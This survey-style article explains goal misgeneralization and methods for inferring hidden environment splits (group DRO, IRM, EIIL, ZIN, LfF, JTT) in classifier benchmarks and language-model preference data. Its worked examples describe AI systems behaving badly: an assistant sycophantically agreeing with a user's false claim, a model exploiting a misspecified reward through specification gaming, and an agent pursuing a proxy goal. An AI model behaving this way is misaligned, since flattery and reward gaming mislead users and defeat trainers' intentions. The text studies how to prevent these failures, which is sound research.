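# Finding hidden environment splits in fine-tuning data to prevent goal misgeneralization

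## Goal misgeneralization, shortcuts and environments

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. It usually starts with a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the training signal but that the trainers don't want the model to rely on. The feature they do want it to rely on is called the intended feature. When the two agree on nearly every training example, a model that follows either one scores well, so the score alone is not enough to tell which one it follows. Environment inference, also called group discovery, refers to methods that search a dataset for the examples on which the two features disagree, without labels marking those examples. Researchers developed these methods mainly on image and text classifiers, and applying them to language model fine-tuning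 data requires some background from both fields.

### A wrong goal, competently pursued

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, defined the failure for any learning system. In a new setting, the model must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit a different goal instead. A model counts as capable if a little prompting or light fine-tuning would get it to do the task well. The network does not need to contain an explicit goal, since observers infer the goal from its behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the failure for agents that learn from reward, such as one that ran to the end of a game level and ignored the coin that earned its reward.

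Suppose a company trains a language model assistant on rated answers to factual questions, and the raters always reward accuracy. Most users who state an opinion in their question happen to be right, so agreeing with the user earns almost the same reward as being accurate. After release, a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a quiz. The assistant agrees, although it answers "Canberra" when users ask without stating an opinion.

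Two other failures would produce the same bad answer. If the raters had preferred flattering answers even when they were false, their feedback would be a wrongly specified reward, and the assistant would have learned what they taught it. Exploiting such a reward is called specification gaming. If the assistant told everybody "Sydney", it would lack the knowledge, which is a failure of capability.

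In real cases, it is harder to tell goal misgeneralization from a wrong reward. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so the feedback fitted the goal "give an informative answer" as well as it fitted the intended goal. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can also be present in one system.

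What a search through the data can achieve depends on whether the labels are correct. If they are, the rare examples where agreement and accuracy diverge teach the model the right lesson, provided it attends to them. But if the raters followed the shortcut, those examples are mislabeled, and giving them more weight makes the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that measures which normally improve generalization may also be useless or harmful against goal misgeneralization, because they can make a model better at pursuing the wrong goal.

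According to Langosco and colleagues, a model takes the shortcut only if training is varied enough to produce robust capabilities and some proxy tracks the intended objective in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are easy to meet, but they do not guarantee the failure. Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended objective, for instance because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent reward.

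### Shortcuts and groups in the Waterbirds dataset

Shah and colleagues also count shortcuts in image classification as goal misgeneralization. One of their examples is a classifier of wolves and huskies that learned to detect snow because all its training photographs of wolves had snow in them. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious because failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. Their caution seems right. A classifier just outputs labels, so what it has learned is a "goal" only in a weak sense, and success on classifiers is indirect evidence about assistants and agents. But the data have the same structure in both cases, and the methods exploit that structure.

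The standard illustration is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against ocean or lake, and 95 per cent of landbirds against forest. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the resulting counts:

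| Group | Shortcut and label | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | agree | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | agree | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | disagree | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | disagree | 56 | 1% |

The background is the shortcut and the bird is the intended feature. The 4,555 images in the first two rows are agreeing examples, on which both point to the same answer. The other 240 are counterexamples, which are correctly labelled but have a background that points to the wrong answer. A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95 per cent of the training set right and every counterexample wrong. A landbird on land that is mislabelled as a waterbird looks exactly like a counterexample but is not one. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels.

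An environment is a part of the data in which the relation between shortcut and label is fixed, though the relation may differ from one environment to another. The agreeing images can form one environment and the counterexamples another. Many papers instead use the background, with land as one environment and water as the other. A group is the subset of examples that share a label and an environment, and both choices of environment yield the four groups in the table. A split is an assignment of the training examples to environments, made by people or by an algorithm.

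### Average loss, worst-group loss and invariance

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1 per cent of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the overall average with the average loss of whichever group is worst off:

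$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. A small group now counts as much as a large one whenever the model does badly on it. The matching yardstick is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 97.3 per cent average test accuracy but only 60.0 per cent on the worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 94.8 and 41.1 per cent. Group DRO at first raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1 per cent on CelebA. This was because a large network can memorize every training example, including the counterexamples, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves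 group DRO little to correct. The full benefit appeared only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training set perfectly, by stopping early or by penalizing large weights. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0 per cent on the worst group of Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on that of CelebA, while average accuracy fell by up to about three points.

A different approach is to look for features whose meaning does not change between environments. Let $\Phi(x)$ be a model's representation of an input, the internal summary from which it predicts. The invariance condition, as Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write it, is

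$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and all environments } e_1, e_2$$

With two classes, this means that inputs with the same representation $h$ have the same distribution of labels in every environment. A representation of the bird's shape satisfies this condition, but a representation of the background badly violates it when the split separates examples whose background matches the bird from counterexamples. Every bird on a land background is then a landbird in the first environment, and none is in the second.

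Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the condition into a training method, known as IRM. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it that predict well, with the restriction that the same $w$ must be the best possible one in each environment separately:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

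where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Since that is hard to optimize, the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

In this version, $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient in that environment is nonzero, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

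Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colour added as a shortcut. The label records whether the digit is 5 or higher, but a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Each image is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and only 10 per cent in the test data. A model that relies on colour with 85 per cent confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, and the IRMv1 penalty increases with both errors. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy on the training data and 17.1 per cent on the test data. IRM reached 70.8 per cent on the training data and 66.9 per cent on the test data, where a model trained on grey images did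 not do much better, at 73.0 per cent.

Group DRO cannot solve this version of the problem, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so minimizing the worst-case error still favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimizing the worst environment's error amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. Consistent with this, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, measured 10.1 per cent worst-group accuracy for group DRO with the original environment labels. Group DRO needs a split in which the shortcut fails in at least one environment, whereas IRM can in principle work if the shortcut is only more reliable in one environment than in another.

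That advantage is less reliable outside toy data. Creager and colleagues report that the guarantees for IRM assume linear data and many environments, and that on some non-linear data the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, not all of them invariant. They also report that in a careful comparison on image tasks, no invariant learning method consistently beat ordinary training.

### The benchmark datasets

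Five datasets recur throughout this literature.

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds, with the background as the shortcut.
- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities that a model must sort into blond and not blond, with gender as the shortcut: 24 per cent of the women are blond but only 2 per cent of the men.
- Colored MNIST is the digit task described above, the only one of the five in which the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended feature can.
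- MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither; negation words such as "never" in the second sentence are the shortcut, since they turn up far more often in contradictions.
- CivilComments consists of online comments that a model must mark as toxic or not, with mentions of groups such as women, Muslims or gay people as the shortcut.

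The shortcuts vary widely in strength. According to LaBonte and colleagues' counts, waterbirds appear in under 2 per cent of images with a land background and 85 per cent of those with a water background. In CivilComments, the share of toxic comments is 8 per cent without an identity term and only 16 per cent with one. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still uses the Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI benchmarks.

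### How fine-tuning data trains a language model

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a language model can continue almost any document. Fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are demonstrations, each pairing a prompt $x$ with a good response $y$. Training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to that response by minimizing the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

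Preference data record a comparison instead. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To learn from such pairs, developers commonly train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

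Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that raters choose the higher-scored response about 88 per cent of the time. The reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, learns its scores by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

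Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for diverging from the initial model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best possible policy for a given reward has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

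$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of the best policy, serves as the response's score:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

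Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In words, the model should raise the probability of the chosen response, relative to its starting value, more than that of the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the penalty for drifting remains, implicit in the use of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (Papers on DPO call $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. In work on environment inference, "reference model" means a first model whose predictions help to find the split.) Rafailov and colleagues also show that a pair has a stronger effect on the model the more wrongly the model currently ranks its two responses.

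Both preference losses are averages over the whole dataset, so minimizing them is ordinary training in the sense used above. If the chosen answer is accurate and also agrees with the user in 95 of every 100 pairs, a reward for agreement ranks those 95 correctly, just as the background predicts the correct label for most training images in Waterbirds. Unlike Waterbirds, preference data has no classes such as "landbird" and "waterbird", because the order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary. There are therefore two groups instead of four, pairs in which the shortcut favours the chosen response and pairs in which it favours the rejected one.

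### Fine-tuning data without marked environments

Knowing the groups helps, but how much depends on the data. Pezeshki and colleagues ran group DRO with groups defined first by class labels alone and then by human group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.3 to 86.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 68.4 to 88.3 on CelebA. The gains were much smaller on the two text datasets, from 68.6 to 73.4 on MultiNLI and from 66.6 to 73.8 on CivilComments, which matters when the target is a language model. The labels need not be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 with the exact groups and 37.8 for ordinary training under the same weight penalty.

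But somebody has to suspect the shortcut before anyone can label it. *Just Train Twice* (2021) retrains a model with extra weight on its own early mistakes. The method needs no group labels in the training set but still uses them in a small validation set, and the paper concedes that practitioners must therefore already know about the spurious correlation. The shortcut in Waterbirds is easy to label because the dataset's makers put it there. Pezeshki and colleagues add that human labels are expensive, and that people may be unable to see the patterns that mislead a network.

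Splits are harder to find in fine-tuning data than in any of the benchmarks. A preference dataset records prompts, responses and choices, but it doesn't mark the pairs on which a shortcut fails. The shortcut might be length, agreement with the user, a confident tone, tidy formatting or something nobody has thought to look for. Any split has to be inferred from the pooled examples, and it is not clear that they contain enough information for this.

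## Whether pooled data can reveal a split at all

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that, in general, no algorithm can find the right split from inputs and labels alone. Two different processes can generate exactly the same pooled data even when the intended feature in one is the shortcut in the other. More data of the same kind does not help, because each combination of features and label occurs with the same frequency under both processes.

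### The same data from two processes

Lin and colleagues' example is a simplified Colored MNIST in which label, shape and colour each take two values. Shape matches the label in 75 per cent of images and colour in 85 per cent. The combinations have these probabilities:

| | Colour matches label | Colour does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.75 |
| Shape does not match | 0.2125 | 0.0375 | 0.25 |
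| Total | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 |

One way to produce this table is a "shape process", which draws a shape at random and copies it into the label with probability 0.75. It then adds a colour that matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. The environments are the same size, so colour matches the label with probability 0.85 overall, and both features match it with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. Shape is the intended feature because its relation to the label is the same in both environments.

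A "colour process" produces the same table. It draws a colour at random, copies it into the label with probability 0.85, and then adds a shape that matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. Colour is now the intended feature and shape is the shortcut. In the pooled data, both features still match the label with probability 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375, and the other three entries are also the same.

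Suppose an algorithm splits the images by whether colour matches the label. Shape is right in 0.6375/0.85 = 75 per cent of the images where colour matches and in 0.1125/0.15 = 75 per cent of those where it doesn't, so shape looks invariant. Colour is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, so it looks like the shortcut. Splitting by whether shape matches the label reverses the result. Colour is then right in 0.6375/0.75 = 85 per cent of one group and 0.2125/0.25 = 85 per cent of the other, so colour looks invariant and shape looks like the shortcut. The table gives no reason to prefer either split.

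The true environment labels would show which process generated the data. Under the shape process, colour predicts the label correctly 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, while shape does so 75 per cent of the time in both. Under the colour process, shape is correct 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in the other, while colour stays at 85 per cent. Pooling the environments removes this difference.

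The example generalizes because a joint distribution can always be factored in a different order, starting with the shortcut, then the label given the shortcut, then the intended feature given both. Lin and colleagues use this to construct, for any pooled dataset of this kind, a second process in which a former shortcut is a cause of the label.

One of the two processes in Lin and colleagues' theorem can still be more believable than the other. They count a feature as invariant if it directly causes the label, whereas in fine-tuning the intended feature is whatever the trainers want. A trainer who learns that a split separates accuracy from agreement with the user can usually tell at once which of the two was intended. So the theorem limits algorithms that work alone more strictly than algorithms whose output a person inspects.

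### What happens when colour is the intended feature

To test this, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a version of Colored MNIST that follows the colour process. In both test sets the shortcut matches the label only 10 per cent of the time. Among the methods they compared was EIIL, the environment inference method of Creager and colleagues, which looks for the split that most strongly violates invariance for a reference model. Another was LfF ("learning from failure"), which concentrates on examples that a biased network gets wrong. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

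| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST (shape intended) | MCOLOR (colour intended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the intended feature alone | no | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL relied on shape in both cases, which works on Colored MNIST but fails badly on MCOLOR, where colour is the intended feature. Only IRM, which was given the true environments, did well on both without being told the intended feature. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and found a similar pattern for their own method, XRM, which did better than ordinary training when shape was the intended feature and worse when colour was.

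The strength of the shortcut matters even when shape is always the intended feature. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label. Above 20 per cent label noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the hand-made environments. Between 10 and 20 per cent, it did worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10 per cent, EIIL failed and ordinary training did well, because the reference model had learned shape and EIIL treated shape as the feature to remove.

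Knowing the true environments does not guarantee a better predictor either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a case in which shape predicts the wrong label 10 per cent of the time in every environment, while colour does so 20 per cent of the time in one environment and 25 per cent in the other. In this case, a simplified form of IRM produces a worse predictor than ordinary training does.

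### Assumptions that break the tie

Any method that works without environment labels must therefore assume something about shortcuts. The most common assumption is that a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, so a reference model learns it first. Creager and colleagues prove that EIIL's ideal split depends on a reference model that uses only the shortcut. They observe that ordinary training produces something close to such a model on Colored MNIST, but on Waterbirds the model learns a mixture of features.

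For language models, the assumption seems reasonable when the shortcut is a feature like length, which is much simpler than accuracy. But sometimes the behaviour trainers want is also simple. The fine-tuning equivalent of MCOLOR would be a case where trainers want the model to answer in the user's own language, but some of the labels are wrong. A method that treats the easiest feature as the shortcut may then train that behaviour away.

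A related assumption is that the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature does, as in the experiments with high label noise. A shortcut that is easier to learn than the intended feature is often more predictive too, but not always. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label less well than the bird does, yet networks still rely on it.

Other methods rely on the assumption that the shortcut varies more than the intended feature. Heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), for instance, clusters the data and relies on the shortcut differing more between clusters. In Lin and colleagues' synthetic classification test, HRM stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance.

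Preference data may allow one more assumption, about the order of events. In the shape process, the colour is generated from the label. But raters see finished responses, so their choice cannot affect accuracy or agreement. If they judge by accuracy alone, agreement should not help predict their choices once accuracy is known, and pooled data could in principle show this.

That is of limited help, because raters also respond to unmeasured qualities, such as thoroughness, that may correlate with length or agreement. And if a developer builds pairs by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, the label comes first and the style depends on it, as colour does in the shape process.

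### Inferred environments that do harm

When such an assumption is wrong, a method that relies on it can do worse than ordinary training, as EIIL's 17.8 per cent on MCOLOR suggests. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) found more such cases in graph data, where each input is a network of connected nodes, such as a molecule.

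The first comparison used four artificial datasets whose graphs combine an intended piece with a shortcut piece. MoleOOD, a method that infers environments, did worse than ordinary training on all four, averaging 43.3 per cent accuracy against 61.8. GIL, which also infers environments, beat ordinary training on three and averaged 64.5. But ordinary training reached 64.6 with a network designed to pick out the relevant part of a graph, so the inferred environments probably contributed little to GIL's gain. On eight more realistic datasets, six of them about drug affinity, MoleOOD scored 61.8 on average, GIL 63.7 and ordinary training 65.8.

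Chen and colleagues propose to rule out the ambiguous cases by requiring "variation consistency", meaning that the same feature must be the better predictor in every environment. This excludes one of their own examples, in which the intended feature is wrong 20 per cent of the time in both environments, while the shortcut is wrong 10 per cent of the time in one and 30 per cent in the other. After pooling, both features are wrong 20 per cent of the time, and swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

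They write that the requirement also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it does not appear to. In both the shape process and the colour process, colour is the better predictor in every environment, so both meet the requirement and still produce identical data. One would also have to know whether the stronger feature is the intended one.

The paper's own method, GALA, nevertheless beat ordinary training on all twelve datasets. It separates the graphs that an assistant model gets right from those it gets wrong, then looks for what graphs with the same label have in common across the two sets. This shows that a split based on errors can be useful in practice. Given the impossibility result, GALA's success must also depend partly on the network or on the kinds of graphs in these datasets.

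### Side information and its conditions

Lin and colleagues' own solution is to use side information $Z$, meaning facts recorded about each example that are neither its input nor its label, such as when or where somebody collected it. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to $K$ environments, and at the same time a representation $\Phi$ that is stable across them:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

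Here $R$ is the average loss, $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the loss weighted by membership in environment $k$, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. If $\omega_k$ does better than $\omega$ in its environment, the representation contains a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments, and the penalty grows. Training chooses $\rho$ to make this penalty as large as possible and $\Phi$ to keep it small.

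The side information has to meet two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ stand for the uncertainty about the label that remains once something else is known, $X_v$ for the intended features and $X_s^k$ for any one shortcut. The first condition is that no environments made from $Z$ improve predictions based on the intended features:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

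The second is that, for every shortcut, some choice of environments reveals a change in its relation to the label:

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, both conditions are necessary and together they are sufficient for ZIN to select the intended features. They have no such guarantee for general non-linear representations. In an artificial dataset where the shortcut's reliability changed only along the second of two location coordinates, the choice of $Z$ made a large difference:

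| Side information | First condition | Second condition | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | met | met | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | met | met | 77.2% |
| First coordinate | met | violated | 16.8% |
| The input itself | violated | met | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | violated | met | 58.9% |

Ordinary training reached 16.6 per cent on the same data, so a field unrelated to the shortcut brought almost no benefit. The last row also explains a weakness of EIIL. Because EIIL can assign each example to any environment, its assignment can depend on the label, which can make even the intended feature look unstable.

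Imperfect side information can still help. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut, ZIN's worst test accuracy rose from 47.6 per cent with one recorded attribute to 67.3 with seven, none of them gender. IRM reached 75.0 when it had the gender labels.

### Metadata in fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning datasets differ in what they record. The public OpenAssistant conversations include a contributor ID, date and language for each message. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, has released votes with the voter, the time and the names of the models. Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness contain little beyond the conversations, which are grouped by how the company collected them. Lin and colleagues did not test such data, but their conditions give some idea of which fields are suitable.

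Splitting the pooled data by the source or topic of the prompt looks promising. Suppose users are nearly always right about cooking but often wrong about tax law. Agreement with the user then predicts raters' choices better for cooking questions than for tax questions. Accuracy should predict their choices about equally well for both topics if the raters are equally competent in both.

Annotator identity is riskier because it can influence the label directly. If some raters reward accuracy and others reward agreement, accuracy predicts the first group's choices better, so it no longer looks invariant across raters. The name of the model that wrote each response is unusable if the chosen response always comes from the same model, because the name then reveals the label.

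Splitting the data by date works only if raters' standards stayed the same while the shortcut's reliability changed. Revising the rating guidelines would violate the first condition. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) similarly warns against time slices in continual learning, because a method that keeps only what is stable over time would discard new patterns.

A developer can partly check a candidate field. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information the environment gives about the true labels, and how much it gives about the predictions of a model trained on the inputs. If the two amounts are nearly equal, the environment is probably linked to the label through the input. On three of four benchmarks, they differed by at most 0.003. The check can detect a field that influences labels directly, but it tests the whole input rather than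 the intended feature alone, so passing it doesn't establish the first condition.

Lopez-Paz, drawing on the philosopher Federica Russo, concludes that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments and that people mostly choose them today. For language models, he suggests using contexts as environments, such as different personas, disciplines or languages, and letting the model propose them. He offers this as a sketch for checking answers after training, not as a tested way to split fine-tuning data. He also notes that varying the context of a single model cannot expose errors found throughout its training corpus.

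### Shortcuts without counterexamples

All of this assumes that the shortcut sometimes fails in the training data. If the chosen response in every training pair is both the more accurate one and the one that agrees with the user, agreement predicts the choice perfectly in every subset of the data, however it is split. Agreement then satisfies the invariance condition as well as accuracy does, and group DRO has no group on which the shortcut fails. Side information does not help either, because no field can meet ZIN's second condition. The game-playing agent that ignored its coin had the same problem, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

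The problem is milder when the shortcut sometimes fails, but equally often in every available environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved for a linear model with Gaussian noise that no amount of data then identifies the intended feature, even when the environments are known. *SplitJEPA* (2026) makes the same point about learned representations, in which a direction that never changes looks just like invariant content. Splitting the same examples differently might still expose the shortcut in this case, but no split can do so when the correlation is perfect.

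Even when the shortcut's reliability differs between environments, a smaller difference requires more examples. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the number of examples required grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number. Their general guarantee also requires at least one more environment than there are independent shortcut directions. Fewer environments can be enough in special cases, but a method that infers only two may miss some shortcuts in a dataset with several.

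Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple way to estimate how diverse candidate environments are. For each feature in an ordinarily trained model's representation, they measure its correlation with the label in every environment and take the gap between the highest and lowest values. The median gap is the estimate. On Waterbirds it was 0.22 with a strong background bias and 0.42 with a weak one, and IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74 and 86 per cent respectively. The estimate is rough, since it was 0.12 on a version of Colored MNIST whose true diversity was zero. When it is low, they recommend collecting more varied environments rather than more examples from similar ones.

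When a correlation is nearly perfect, wrong labels can outnumber counterexamples. If 0.1 per cent of 10,000 preference pairs are counterexamples and 1 per cent have the wrong label, a search for pairs that break the correlation would return about 110, of which only about 10 would be counterexamples.

In such cases developers need new data, such as prompts in which users state false opinions, with responses rated by people who check the facts. A developer who does not suspect the shortcut can only make the prompts and responses more varied and hope that some are counterexamples.

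## Splitting by the errors of a biased model

The most common way to find a split without environment labels is to let a reference model learn the easier feature, presumably the shortcut, and treat the examples it gets wrong as the likely counterexamples. On Waterbirds, the errors of a model that used only the background would perfectly separate the counterexamples from the other examples. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) still describes this as a common strategy when group labels are missing.

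Real reference models are less purely biased. A large network can memorize the counterexamples, which leaves almost no training errors to split by, and a network that has learned something about birds gets some counterexamples right. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with these two problems.

### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) began by testing when a shortcut does harm. They used a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the digit in 99 per cent of training images. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3 per cent accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4 per cent after training on data without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation made almost no difference (99.97 against 100 per cent). Colour is easier to learn than shape, so a network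 can use colour to name the digit but does not use shape to name the colour.

The difference also appears during training. When the shortcut is the easier feature, the loss on agreeing examples soon falls to nearly zero, while the loss on counterexamples rises at first and starts to fall only later.

The method, known as LfF, exaggerates this early bias. It trains two networks at the same time. The reference model $f_B$ minimizes a loss called generalized cross-entropy:

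$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label, CE is the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The second formula shows that with $q = 0.7$, an example with $p_y = 0.9$ keeps 93 per cent of its usual influence on training, while one with $p_y = 0.1$ keeps only 20 per cent. The examples that the network gets right early are mostly agreeing ones, so this weighting reinforces the network's bias.

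The second network, $f_D$, is the one the developer wants to keep. It minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

$$\mathcal{W}(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

Suppose $f_D$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for two images, one a counterexample and the other an agreeing example. If $f_B$ gives the correct label 0.1 for the counterexample and 0.95 for the agreeing example, the weights are 0.77 and 0.07.

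When colour matched the digit in 99.5 per cent of training images, LfF raised accuracy on the unbiased test images from 35.3 to 63.4 per cent. Group DRO, which was given the true group labels, reached 59.7 per cent.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) simplifies this by using an ordinary loss and training the two models one after the other. It stops training the reference model early, before the model has memorized the counterexamples, and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies into an error set. It then trains a new model on the whole dataset, with every example in the error set repeated many times.

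The results depend heavily on when the reference model stops training. If it trains too briefly, it gets all kinds of examples wrong, and if it trains for too long, the error set is nearly empty. On Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high when the reference model had trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and dropped when the training time was far outside that range.

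With a good stopping time, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds, from 47.2 to 81.1 on CelebA, from 67.9 to 72.6 on MultiNLI and from 57.4 to 69.3 on CivilComments. On average, this closed 75 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

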